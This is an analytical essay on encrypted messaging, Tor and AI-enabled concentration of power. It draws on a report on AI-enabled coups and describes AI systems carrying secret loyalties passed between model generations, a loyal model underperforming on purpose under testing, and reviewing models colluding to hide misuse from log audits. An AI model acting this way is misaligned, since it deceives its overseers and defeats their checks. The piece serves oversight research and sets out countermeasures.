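# Private communication, anonymity tools and the concentration of power over AI

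## What private communication hides and how AI power is overseen

Private communication tools are programs that hide the content of a conversation, or the fact that it took place, from outsiders. Dissidents, journalists and company insiders rely on them, but AI company executives and the officials who regulate or buy from those companies can use them too. The tools therefore matter for the oversight of AI, which is the ability of courts, regulators, legislatures, boards, auditors and the press to learn what an actor does and hold it to account.

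Suppose the chief executive of an AI company and a government official agree by text message that she will give his agency early access to a new model and he will let an inquiry lapse. They use an encrypted app set to delete every message after one week, which could make it hard for anyone else to find out about the agreement.

The answer depends on what exactly the app hides, and the word "privacy" runs four things together:

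- Hidden content. End-to-end encryption is encryption under which only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, and the company that carries it cannot.
- Hidden metadata. Metadata is data about a message other than its content, such as who wrote to whom, when and from where.
- Hidden identity. An anonymity tool is software that hides who is communicating or using a service. The best known is Tor, which relays traffic through several computers.
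- Missing records. Disappearing messages are messages that an app deletes from all devices after a set time.

A tool can provide encryption, metadata protection, anonymity or deletion without providing the others. An app may encrypt every message and still log who wrote to whom, and a person may connect through Tor and then sign her own name. The first three protections keep information from outsiders but leave it with the participants. Deletion removes it from the participants too, so they cannot hand it over if someone later tries to compel them.

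### One message, from phone to phone

Suppose the two use Signal, a non-profit messaging app. The executive's phone encrypts the message before sending it. If the official also has the app on a laptop, her phone encrypts a separate copy for each of his devices, and the server does little more than forward the copies, according to *Careless Whisper* (2024), a study of how delivery receipts expose users of messaging apps.

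A server normally needs the sender's address too, to stop impersonation and spam. Writing for Signal, jlund (2018) described in *Technology preview* how the organisation had tried to do without it, using a feature called sealed sender. The sender's phone puts a short-lived certificate of the sender's identity inside the encrypted envelope and sends it without logging in. To keep out spam, the server accepts the envelope only with a token that the recipient shares with his contacts. The recipient's phone then opens the envelope and checks the certificate. The server can still see that somebody sent the recipient something, when they sent it and from which internet address. jlund acknowledged that timing and internet addresses still needed work.

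Timing alone may be enough to identify the executive. *Improving Signal's Sealed Sender* (Martiny, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that uses delivery receipts, which the recipient's phone sends automatically, after a median of about 1.5 seconds if it is online. The server's operator can note which accounts receive something just after each message to the official. Most of those accounts belong to strangers and appear only once, while the executive's appears every time. In the researchers' models, Signal could link the two people after as few as five messages. Using Tor would not protect them, because the attack does not use internet addresses. Martiny and colleagues did not believe that anyone was using the attack, did not study group chats, and pointed out that other services did not try to hide the sender at all. The result therefore concerns what a carrier could do if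 a government compelled it to monitor messages, not what its existing records contain.

The network, meaning the mobile operator or internet provider, cannot read the message either. But every packet of internet data has a routing header that discloses its source, destination, size and timing however well the sender encrypts the rest, as the Tor Project's *What Tor is, how it works, and why people use it* explains. Here the destination is Signal's server, so the executive's provider can see that she used Signal at a given minute. To guess that she was writing to the official, it would also need to see his connection.

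A court can send an order to the carrier, to a company that stores backups, or to the two people, but it would get very little from Signal. Signal (2026) published its answer to a US grand jury subpoena that listed 37 phone numbers and requested only the creation and last connection times of each account. Seven of the numbers had no account, Signal had nothing for the relevant period on another 24, and it supplied data on the remaining six.

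Other messaging services can disclose more. Just Security's *We Now Know What Information the FBI Can Obtain* describes an FBI chart of what investigators could get from nine messaging apps through legal process as of November 2020. Given a warrant, WhatsApp would disclose which users had the target in their address books. Apple would provide 25 days of iMessage lookups to and from a number, whether or not a conversation followed. If an iMessage user had turned on cloud backups, Apple's response to a warrant included the encryption key, which let investigators read the messages. The chart is partly out of date (WhatsApp has since begun to offer encrypted backups), but investigators can still get messages this way when someone keeps a readable copy in the cloud.

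A court could instead order the participants to produce their messages, since they can read them. *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, a post on a cryptography blog, says that end-to-end encryption doesn't promise to prevent disclosure through screenshots, unencrypted backups or a device that its owner hands over in a civil lawsuit. During the week, a court that knew whom to ask could therefore get the whole text. Afterwards, it could still question both people under oath, but it would depend on what they remembered and were willing to say.

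Signal starts the timer on the sender's copy of a disappearing message when she sends it and on the recipient's copy when he reads it. With a one-week timer, an official who opens the message ten days late still has it after the sender's copy has been deleted. The longest setting is four weeks. Signal warns users on its help page not to rely on the feature against the person they are writing to, who can always photograph the screen with another camera.

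A thief who breaks into the server gets encrypted text, but one who takes an unlocked phone can read any messages the timer has not yet deleted, and a forensic laboratory may find more on the same phone. According to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*, the FBI recovered incoming Signal messages from a defendant's iPhone after the app had been removed, because the phone had stored copies in its notification database. The blog post *FBI Extracts Deleted Signal Messages from iPhone Notification Database* adds that this requires physical access and specialised software, and that Signal has a setting that keeps message text out of notifications. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.4.2 and iPadOS 26.4.2* (2026) lists a fix, dated 22 April, that closed this gap. The case still suggests that "deleted from all devices" describes what the app does,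 and that other parts of the phone may keep copies.

After a week, the carrier's files pose little risk to the executive and the official, but either of them could still reveal the exchange, as could anyone they told.

### Onion routing

So far neither of them has hidden who they are. For that they would need an anonymity tool such as Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays. It had about 10,000 relays and 3 million daily users in May 2026, by the figures that Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InstantCoFFEA*, give. Tor's method, onion routing, has three steps:

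1. The user's software picks a path, usually through three relays, and agrees a separate encryption key with each of them, extending the path one hop at a time.
2. It wraps the data in one layer of encryption per relay. Each relay removes a layer and passes on what remains. A relay handles only the addresses of its two neighbours on the path, so the entry relay has the user's address without the destination, and the exit relay has the destination without the user's address.
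3. The exit relay delivers the data, and the website or service at the far end sees the exit relay's address in place of the user's. After about ten minutes the software moves new requests to a fresh path.

Tor has to be fast enough for browsing and chat, so a burst of packets that enters the network leaves moments later with much the same timing. An observer who watches both the user's connection and the exit can use that timing to match the two. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson's 2004 design paper, *Tor*, explicitly does not claim to protect against this. Older systems that delay and shuffle messages resist it better, but the delays make interactive use impractical. Tor also does not hide the fact that a person is using it. Users can undo its protection themselves, too. The Tor Project's *Limitations and remaining attacks against Tor's anonymity* warns that when one path carries both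 named and anonymous traffic, someone at the exit may be able to connect them.

A proposal in the Tor Project's specifications gives an estimate of how much traffic the weakness exposes. Because the software picks entry and exit at random, an observer who watches a fraction *c/n* of the network's entry and exit capacity should expect to unmask (*c/n*)² of the traffic. Someone who watches a tenth of the capacity would unmask about a hundredth of the traffic.

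That estimate assumes the observer always matches traffic correctly when it sees both ends, but matching is far from perfect when there are many users. Hong and colleagues simulated an attacker who runs some of the relays. In one setting, the attacker saw 13,889 traffic flows on the entry side and 36,300 on the exit side. Only 352 pairs belonged together, or roughly one in every 1.4 million possible pairs. On a standard score for such searches, where 1 is perfect, their method reached 0.96 in a typical test and 0.53 when true matches were this rare. These scores apply to an attacker searching many users' traffic for unknown pairs. An agency that already suspects two people needs to compare only their traffic, and the Tor Project's *About Tor* treats confirming such a suspicion as the realistic use of the technique.

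### Why frontier AI raises the stakes

Concentration of power occurs when a small group gains control over a state, an economy or advanced AI, and others can no longer check that control. A company can be very large without meeting this definition, as long as courts, competitors or voters can still stop it.

Frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, raises the concern partly because so few companies build it. Training such a model takes specialised chips, large data centres and more money than most firms or universities can raise. *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (Whittaker, 2024) argued that the public had already let a handful of companies and their investors make the decisions about its technological infrastructure, and that the same companies were leading the rush to bigger AI models. In Whittaker's account, the campaigners of the 1990s won the right to strong encryption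 but did not get privacy, because companies still chose where to use it. She is the president of Signal and has a stake in that argument, and she does not measure how concentrated the industry is. But few firms can afford to train frontier models, whether or not her account is right.

An AI company's leaders decide who may use a new model, with which safeguards, and whether their own staff or a favoured agency gets it first. A few people can make these decisions in a group chat. If AI also takes over work that once needed many people's cooperation, the leaders have fewer people to persuade and fewer who might refuse. This is the worry behind the term "AI-enabled coup", which means a small group using AI in this way to seize power illegitimately.

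### The channels of oversight

Outsiders learn what AI developers and governments are doing through fairly few channels, and the four kinds of hiding affect some of these channels much more than others.

| Channel | How it works | What damages it | What leaves it mostly intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered disclosure | A judge orders participants or carriers to produce evidence | Missing records; for orders to carriers, also hidden content and metadata | Hidden content, when the order goes to a participant |
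| Public-records law | Members of the public request documents from a government body | Missing records | Hidden content and metadata |
| Regulators' information requests | An agency requires a company to answer questions and supply documents | Missing records | Hidden content and metadata |
| Outside audits | Independent examiners inspect models, test results and logs | Missing records, if the audit covers how leaders took decisions | Hidden content, metadata and identity |
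| Providers' monitoring of model use | The company that runs a model checks requests for misuse | Hidden identity; hidden content, if the provider cannot read requests | Disappearing messages between people |
| Whistleblowers and the press | Insiders pass on what they know and reporters check it | Missing records | Hidden content, metadata and identity, which also protect the source |

Missing records come up so often because most of these channels depend on documents. A law can forbid deleting records, but no one can enforce it until someone notices that they are missing, and a deleted chat on a personal phone may leave no visible gap. Public-records law also generally covers only public bodies, so a requester could get the executive's messages only through the official's copy.

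Encryption is the biggest obstacle to an overseer who tries to obtain messages without going through the participants, by tapping the line or asking the carrier. It is a much smaller obstacle to a regulator with the power to demand documents from the company, because the company's staff can read their own messages.

Overseers can learn much of what they need to know about AI without reading private messages. An auditor can test a model for dangerous abilities without knowing what its developers say to each other. But the auditor could easily miss a private bargain between an executive and an official, unless logs showed that an agency had used the model before its release.

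Monitoring of model use differs from other forms of oversight because the provider's computers ordinarily have to read a request to answer it. A customer who connects through Tor hides her identity, but the provider can still read her request. Engineers have proposed ways to change what the provider learns, including anonymous credentials (cryptographic proofs that a user meets a condition without revealing her name) and trusted hardware (an area of a chip that isolates a computation from the machine's owner). Monitoring may catch a customer who misuses a model, but because the developer operates it, it is a weak check on the people who can switch it off.

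Whistleblowers and reporters can often use a channel only because it hides their communication. Martiny and colleagues give the example of a whistleblower writing to a journalist, where contact alone can reveal what the conversation is about. But disappearing messages hurt the same people by leaving them with a story and no document. An aide in the executive's chat would have about a week to photograph the screen before the messages disappeared.

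## The case that secret communication helps the powerful act together

People who plan to seize or abuse power together face a coordination problem. Each wants to join only if enough others will, because a plot that half its members abandon will probably fail, and those who went ahead will be punished. A safe private channel lets them find out who is willing, settle terms and agree on a date. Without one, asking the wrong person is dangerous, so a plot with plenty of potential support may never start.

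*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is a report from the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state. It argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer who would privately welcome a coup has good reason not to take part if he thinks everyone else will stay loyal.

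### When joining is worth the risk

Suppose a participant gains *g* if the plot succeeds, loses *c* if it fails, and gets nothing if she stays out. If she puts the chance of success at *s*, joining is worth *sg* − (1 − *s*)*c* to her on average. That is positive when

*s* > *c*/(*g* + *c*)

With *g* = 1 and *c* = 4, she joins only if she thinks the plot is more than 80% likely to succeed. Failed plotters can go to prison or worse, so a loss four times the gain does not seem extreme.

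Suppose a plot needs the head of an AI company, a minister and a general. Each thinks it has a 90% chance of success if all three take part and no chance otherwise. So all three will join if they expect each other to, and stay out if they don't, even though their aims are the same in both cases.

Suppose that before they talk, each plotter thinks the other two are each 70% likely to join. The chance that both will join is 49%, which puts the chance of success at 44%. None of them joins, although all three would like the plot to happen. Then they open a group chat and commit to the plot, and each now thinks the other two are each 97% likely to go through with it. The chance of success rises to about 85%, and they all join.

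The chat also has to be safe. If they think there is a 20% chance that somebody intercepts it and stops them, the 85% falls to 68% and they stay at home again. If they think the chance is 2%, it falls only to 83% and they go ahead. With these invented numbers, they go ahead only if they put the risk of interception below about 5.5%. End-to-end encryption could plausibly lower their estimate that far.

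A group chat is better for this purpose than separate conversations, because everyone sees everyone else commit and knows that the others have seen it too. In separate conversations, the general may learn that the minister has agreed to join, but not whether the minister knows that the executive has too. Disappearing messages also make people franker, because the others could normally use a written promise against them later.

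None of this makes the three trustworthy. An informer in the chat can read every message despite the encryption, and a promise is easier to break when the written record of it disappears after a week. The jump from 70% to 97% depends on how well they know each other, which an app cannot change. The app can only make it less dangerous for people who already partly trust each other to find out what the others think.

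Only the core of the group needs the private channel. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. They add that coups often succeed by appearing inevitable, which discourages opposition. Once the coup begins, its leaders want everybody to hear about it. In one of their scenarios, a few officers hack an AI system that most of the military uses for advice, and use it to tell everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. An officer who has never spoken to a plotter then has the same reason to go along as one who was in the private channel from the start.

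### What sellers do when they can talk

Researchers can't study coups in a laboratory, but economists have run many experiments on price fixing, which poses a similar problem. Sellers would all earn more if they kept prices high, yet each can win customers by undercutting the rest. Experiments are useful here because undetected illegal cartels leave almost no data.

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, studied experimental markets in which a few sellers each set a price. In theory, buyers in such a market go to the cheapest seller, and undercutting drives the price down to cost. The experimenters varied the number of sellers and compared pricing with and without communication. The study found strong evidence that communication raised profits whatever the number of firms, and medium-sized industries gained the most. Participants used communication to agree on pricing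 schemes and settle disputes, and they continued to collude successfully after they could no longer communicate.

Very small groups may gain less from secret communication because they can coordinate without it. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran experimental markets of two, four and six firms in which sellers chose how much to produce, with and without written messages. Pairs found it easier than larger groups to collude without messages. Firms that can do this have less reason to set up a cartel, since they already earn high profits without the risk. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so a lack of secret messages between them would not show that they were competing hard.

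The kind of communication also affects whether collusion lasts. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn limited some participants to a set of messages that did not let them say what they would do if the other side cheated. Collusion jumped at first and then quickly collapsed. Other participants could write whatever they liked in a chat window before playing. Their collusion also slipped at first, but it recovered over time. This suggests that public hints, such as a remark in a speech or a call with investors, are a poor substitute for a conversation in which people can make conditional promises and threats. People are probably least willing to make those promises and threats on the record.

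Suppose an executive offers an official early access to a model in return for letting an inquiry lapse. If the finding that collusion outlasts communication applies here too, they would need a private channel only briefly. A court that later ordered them to keep all their messages might find nothing improper in the new ones, because they would already have settled the terms and each could see that the other was keeping to them.

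These experiments are a weak guide to coups. A coup happens once, whereas sellers in the experiments meet repeatedly and can punish a cheat in the next round. Plotters also risk their freedom, while laboratory participants risk only some of the session's earnings. The results are a better guide to a slow exchange of favours between companies and officials, which also repeats and lets each side retaliate.

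A bigger limitation is that these experiments compare talking with not talking, rather than secret talk with talk that a regulator might read. They support the claim that communication helps people collude, but they don't measure how much encryption or deletion adds. Executives and ministers could always talk privately on a walk, so the claim that messaging apps have made much difference rests mostly on how much easier the apps are to use.

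### How advanced AI could help a small group seize power

Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, well beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They think the people most likely to plot a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, but they don't estimate how many would try. They describe three things that would make a coup easier.

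An AI workforce could answer to a single leader. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or report it. AI systems that replace these people might do neither. A leader could get such systems deployed without announcing any bad intention. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a request that military AI obey his orders sounds reasonable. It is also hard to specify in advance when a machine should refuse, for instance in a crisis where authorities disagree about what is legal. A war could also rush everyone into deploying poorly tested systems.

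AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. In the report's scenario, a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation then passes this loyalty on to the next, until a government buys one of the later systems and puts it in charge of weapons. In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because developers could train only basic deception into models and the training took a lot of technical work. Automated AI research would remove the people who do that work and who might notice the secret loyalty.

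The remaining risk is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs, faster progress at whichever company automates its research first, and government centralisation could reduce the number of frontier projects. Within a project, most staff would not have access to the most dangerous abilities, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, arguing that monitoring slows her down or creates legal liability.

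Exclusive access to advanced AI, loyal AI systems and hidden loyalties reinforce one another. A head of state with exclusive access to the best AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and a chief executive with the best research systems could hide loyalties in AI systems where nobody else can find them.

Much of this would be invisible to outsiders even if no one hid any messages. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Davidson and colleagues wrote that no rule then required developers to disclose publicly what those internal models could do. A secretly loyal model could also underperform on purpose when outsiders tested it. Outsiders would therefore have to work to learn what an AI project was doing. Messages between people matter most while the project still needs people. An executive who wants to tamper with a model today has to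 involve several engineers, and a private chat would be a natural place to recruit them.

Davidson and colleagues propose countermeasures of three kinds:

- Rules on what AI may do. Developers would write into their models' specifications and government contracts that AI must follow the law and must refuse to help anyone get round security or insert secret loyalties. Militaries would develop their systems with AI from several independent projects, and no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup.
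- Technical enforcement. Developers would train models to refuse, log their use and review the logs later, because some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions. Auditors would examine models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Using a model without safeguards could require several people's permission. Copies of a model's digital fingerprint, stored in several safe places, would let people check that nobody had altered it.
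- More people with knowledge and power. Companies would tell staff, officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors what their models can do and who is using them for what. They would share access to the models as widely as safety allows. AI systems would alert independent parties if someone asked for help with a coup.

None of the measures the report recommends requires anyone to read private messages. One of them, secure channels for whistleblowers, depends on private communication and is meant as a backup in case the other forms of transparency fail.

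Davidson and colleagues accept that some powerful leaders might simply remove the safeguards. But they argue that a government cannot change a supplier's contract terms alone, that other powerful people would resist losing their share of information and control, and that many would-be plotters are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up. The last point seems fairly persuasive for the early stages, when a chief executive has not yet decided to do anything wrong. It is less reassuring when someone already controls the most capable systems. The report's argument relies on scenarios, and no historical case tests its central assumption that AI could replace soldiers and officials well enough for a coup to succeed.

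### Fewer people to keep quiet

If that assumption is right, it weakens the case for worrying about secret messages in particular. In the example of the executive, the minister and the general, the executive needed a chat because she could not be sure of the other two. If AI systems can do their jobs, she only has to judge whether the plan will work. If she thinks it has a 90% chance, she goes ahead without writing to anyone. She also no longer has to share what she gains, and if that triples *g*, the chance of success she needs falls from 80% to 57%.

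A smaller group is also less likely to give itself away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long people can keep a secret. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have needed far too many silent participants, but the formula applies to small groups as well. Suppose *N* people know the secret and each has a chance *p* of giving it away in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

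φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes treated leaks as random events that arrive at this average rate, and assumed that a single leak exposes the secret. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ)

He estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. The US National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance programme stayed secret for about six years, and he counted the agency's 30,000 staff as people who might have talked. For the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, he used 6,700 people and 25 years. For misleading forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, he used 500 people and six years. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for *p*. That gave about 4.1 in a million per person per year for PRISM, 4.2 in a million for Tuskegee and 245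 in a million for the FBI. His main results use the lowest figure.

Applied to a secret that a group must keep for five years, the formula gives these chances of a leak:

| People who know | With the lowest *p* (PRISM) | With the highest *p* (FBI) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1% |

In both columns, using AI to cut a plot from 10,000 people to 100 makes it much less likely that a member will expose it. But the columns differ by a factor of more than 50 for small groups, so the individual percentages deserve little weight.

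Critics found an error in the paper within days. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a constant leak rate in cases where the group shrinks as its members die. His curves for those cases rose and then fell, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the leak rate over time. The correction did not change the results for groups of constant size, which are the only groups in the table above.

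Another commenter on the same page, mjrobbins, objected that nobody can derive a general value of *p* from three cases when one of them is over 50 times larger than the others. The correction does not resolve this. The journal's handling editor replied that no estimates had existed before and that Grimes had chosen the lowest of his three. This is a fair defence of the original purpose, because anyone arguing that a huge conspiracy would leak should assume that people are good at keeping secrets. But the lowest *p* makes small plots look more dangerous, so it is not the cautious choice for someone worried about them. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the corrected formula but takes *p* from the earlier paper.

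The formula also behaves oddly for very large groups. Because φ can never exceed 1, even a million participants would have about a 37% chance of getting through the first year. This limit barely affects groups of 100 or fewer.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen objected in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that Grimes had sampled only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many did not. That would make *p* too high. But Grimes also counted whole agencies as if everybody in them knew, which makes *p* too low. Grimes acknowledged both problems, and the second error can be very large. He noted that 28 people had done the hair analysis at the centre of the FBI scandal. If those 28 are the group, the same method gives a *p* of about 4 in 1,000, and a secret shared by 100 people would have an 83% chance of leaking within five years. A secret shared by five people would still have only about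 a 10% chance.

Hagen also took up a point by another philosopher, M Dentith, that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, for example, worked as a contractor and discovered the surveillance programme. The three cases are therefore better evidence of how often a colleague finds out and objects than of how often a participant defects. This strengthens the worry about AI, because a company that automates its research loses both the accomplices who might confess and the bystanders who have done much of the exposing.

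Plotters also may not need five years of secrecy, since Hagen pointed out that many conspiracies have to stay secret only until they succeed. A group of 100 that needs two months of silence would face a 0.4% chance of a leak, even with Grimes's highest *p*. Not every leak exposes a secret, either. Hagen gave examples of apparent confessions that never turned a theory into an accepted fact. Disappearing messages may do little to stop an accomplice from talking, but they could help plotters most by leaving her with no evidence to support her account.

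So the leak argument gives little reason to expect that small conspiracies will be exposed. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross examined three versions of the argument and concluded that none rules out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else. Grimes himself thought successful conspiracies probably stay secret because few people take part, not because the participants are unusually discreet. AI that does the work of accomplices would let more conspiracies stay that small.

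### From messages to logs

A person who uses AI systems in place of accomplices still has to tell them what to do. If the company running the systems logs those instructions, investigators could look there for the evidence they once looked for in a group chat. The logs would record who asked for what, how much computing power they used and what the model did in response.

A company that runs a model can usually read the instructions sent to it, so it can log them without weakening anyone's encryption. For the most dangerous capabilities, an overseer might therefore learn more from a rule about logs than from one about messaging apps.

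If the developer operates the monitoring, an executive under suspicion may be able to switch it off or have a copy of the model run somewhere that keeps no logs. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that holds against the most senior insiders. They suggest allowing access to unguarded models only through interfaces that record every use, or only with several people's permission. Sending copies of the records to someone outside the company would also help, because the executive could not then erase them alone.

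For now, humans would still leave some of the evidence. Somebody has to persuade a defence ministry to buy the system, a regulator to ignore it and a board not to ask questions. Those conversations could take place in disappearing chats, which logs of model use would not contain. The logs would hold a larger share of the evidence only as AI took over more of the work, which might happen earlier inside AI companies than in governments.

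Someone would also have to review the logs, and there would probably be so many that AI would have to do much of the work. The review would be worthless if the reviewing systems shared the loyalty they were supposed to detect. The proposal that AI systems report requests for help with a coup has the same weakness. In Grimes's model, every additional person makes a leak more likely because each might independently decide to talk. Copies of one AI model do not act independently. A plotter could hardly use a model whose developer had trained it to report such requests, since almost any copy would do so. But if someone had secretly trained the model to stay quiet, using more copies would not make a leak more likely.

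## The case that privacy limits the powerful

People who want to stop an abuse of power have a coordination problem too. A civil servant who would refuse an illegal order wants to know whether her colleagues would also refuse, because if she refuses alone she will probably lose her job and change nothing. They may all refuse if she can ask them safely, but if her superiors can read her messages, they can dismiss her before anyone replies.

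Defenders of privacy think its role in limiting the powerful matters more than the help that secret messages give to plotters. Leaders can already meet in private offices, choose loyal staff and classify documents. Most other people have only the privacy their phones provide, so they lose more when private messaging disappears.

### Freedom, order and progress

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, defended this view in his April 2025 essay *Why I support privacy*. *Analysis of Vitalik Buterin's Privacy* (2025), a blog post about the essay, groups his reasons under freedom, order and progress.

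In his argument about freedom, Buterin responds to the "transparent society", an idea popular in the 2000s that life would become fairer if everyone could watch everyone else, including their rulers. *Web3 Devs Must Prioritise Privacy As Govt Can't Be Trusted* (McDonald, 2025) reports that he thought this idea relied on two assumptions. The first was that world leaders would be generally well-intentioned and sane. The second was that culture would keep improving, so nobody would need to fear harsh judgement from their peers. Buterin argued that there was no longer any major country where people broadly agreed that the first was true, and that tolerance was falling.

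Buterin also described how a stranger secretly photographed him in Chiang Mai and put the picture online, according to BlockTempo's *Privacy Is the Cornerstone of the AI Era*. He acknowledged that his fame makes him unusual, but argued that privacy protects everyone whenever they are in a minority.

The argument about order starts from the secret ballot. In an election with *N* voters, each has roughly a 1/*N* chance of changing the outcome. A voter who values her candidate's victory at *B* gains only about *B*/*N* by voting for him, while a bribe or a threat affects her directly. If there are 100,000 voters and the victory is worth $10,000 to her, her vote is worth ten cents to her, and someone could buy it for a dollar. The secret ballot prevents this because the buyer cannot check how she voted. She could take the dollar and vote as she liked, so he has no reason to offer it.

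Buterin applies the same reasoning to judges, immigration officers, content moderators and people who award contracts for governments or companies. They all make decisions on behalf of others, and an outsider may care far more about one of those decisions than they do.

Buterin also uses cooperative game theory, which studies how people form groups when they can make binding deals. A settlement is in the "core" if no group could do better by breaking away from it, and in many situations no such settlement exists. Suppose three people divide $90 by majority vote. If they agree on $30 each, two of them can exclude the third and take $45 each. The third can then offer one of those two $60 and keep $30. A majority can overturn any split in this way. He concluded that if everyone could watch everyone else and make deals over what they did, institutions would collapse into shifting alliances, and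 that if only a few people could watch, those few would have a monopoly on coordination.

This is a good argument for the secret ballot but a weaker one for private messaging. A voter cannot prove how she voted even if she wants to. A procurement officer who writes to a bidder on an encrypted app can promise her the contract, send her a photograph of the signed decision and hide the exchange from everyone else. Secrecy would protect the officer from pressure if it hid his decision from the bidder, but here it hides their conversation from auditors, which helps her corrupt him.

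Buterin also argues that privacy supports progress, because people will share useful data, such as health records or readings from air-quality monitors, only if sharing it is safe. He hopes cryptography can make it safe. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. For example, a Canadian passport holder could prove that they are over 18 and disclose nothing else. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Both techniques have limits. In the passport example, Narula (2025) points out that somebody still has to issue the credential, and an authoritarian government can deny it to citizens it dislikes.

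Buterin thought AI made the problem more urgent. The Daily Hodl's *Vitalik Buterin Says Rise of AI Means Need for Crypto Privacy* (2025) quotes him as writing that AI was greatly increasing what a central body could collect and analyse, while people were voluntarily sharing far more data. This makes stored data more dangerous, because an agency may hold years of messages that nobody had time to read, and a model could now read them all.

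Buterin wrote that "in some cases, I support limits to privacy too." The Daily Hodl describes these limits as applying to large corporations and powerful individuals, but the example in the two fuller accounts is modest. It is a ban on non-compete clauses, which stop employees from leaving to work for a rival. A ban would let companies' knowledge spread as people change jobs, but it would not help anyone read an executive's messages. Buterin wanted privacy tools for everyone because he thought the most pressing risk was a world in which the most powerful people and countries had lots of data on everybody and everybody else could see almost nothing.

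### What the watcher gains

In *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013), the law professor Neil Richards argued that surveillance does harm in two ways. People who think they are being watched become less willing to read, think and talk about controversial ideas, an effect that researchers have since tried to measure. Surveillance also gives the watcher power over the people being watched, even if they never find out.

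Richards's main example of the power surveillance gives the watcher is the FBI's treatment of Martin Luther King. The bureau tapped King's home telephone from October 1963 until mid-1965 and acknowledged hiding microphones in his hotel and motel rooms 16 times. It wanted material on his private life that it could use to "completely discredit" him. Richards adds that even an honest official gains power from this kind of surveillance. An official who comes across a minor crime unrelated to the inquiry can choose whether to prosecute, which gives the person being watched a reason to please the official.

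Watchers can also persuade and sort people. Richards describes how the retailer Target worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant, and sent them offers at a time when their shopping habits were likely to change. In a much worse case, the American, Canadian and German governments used census records during the Second World War to find people to send to internment or concentration camps. The people who answered the census could not have known that officials would use their answers this way.

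The danger can outlast the government that collected the data. Most former communist states in Eastern Europe have passed laws that restrict access to secret police files, mainly to prevent the blackmail of political candidates. Richards reports that the laws have not fully worked.

The King case also supports the opposite view, because privacy that would have protected King from the FBI could also have protected the FBI from Congress. The public knows what the FBI intended partly because congressional investigators in 1976 could quote an internal memo from January 1964. If the officials had used disappearing messages, there might have been no memo to quote.

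Richards proposed limiting surveillance, not abolishing it. He argued that democracies should ban domestic programmes whose existence is secret, reject total surveillance of the internet, and require meaningful approval by a judge before the government monitors anyone's internet use. He also wanted courts to treat surveillance as a harm in itself. Courts often dismissed challenges because the challengers could not show that anyone was watching them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court called one such claim "too speculative".

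A published reply, *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, agreed that privacy matters for intellectual development but argued that this was too narrow a basis for policy. It recommended limiting technologies that enable broad and indiscriminate surveillance. That approach seems to suit AI better, since AI mainly changes how many people a government has the resources to watch.

### Companies as watchers

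Governments can often get data from companies instead of collecting it themselves. In her speech on the 1990s, Whittaker argued that the US government encouraged companies to watch their customers when, in 1997, it endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the internet and put no restrictions on private surveillance. Officials could then quietly ask the companies for data that the government could not have imagined collecting itself, and in many cases could not have collected legally. Classification and corporate secrecy hid the arrangement from the public.

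Whittaker gave the example of Jessica Burgess, a mother in Nebraska who had helped her daughter end a pregnancy. Burgess was serving two years in prison in 2024, and key evidence against her came from unencrypted Facebook messages that Meta had given to the police. Whittaker argued that a company will ultimately obey its government, whatever that government is trying to punish.

Whittaker sees AI as an extension of the same business. The companies with the most personal data and computing power had an advantage when AI began to depend on both, and they now have a reason to collect more. Their models also produce new data by making guesses about people. Some of this is too general, because a company can train a model to write code without knowing anyone's location or religion. But customers also tell chatbots a great deal about themselves, and those conversations can end up in court. *Defending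 Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, concluded that AI companies can be forced to disclose chat logs they can connect to a person, and that data is safe in the long run only if the company never has it.

### The cost of reading a city's messages

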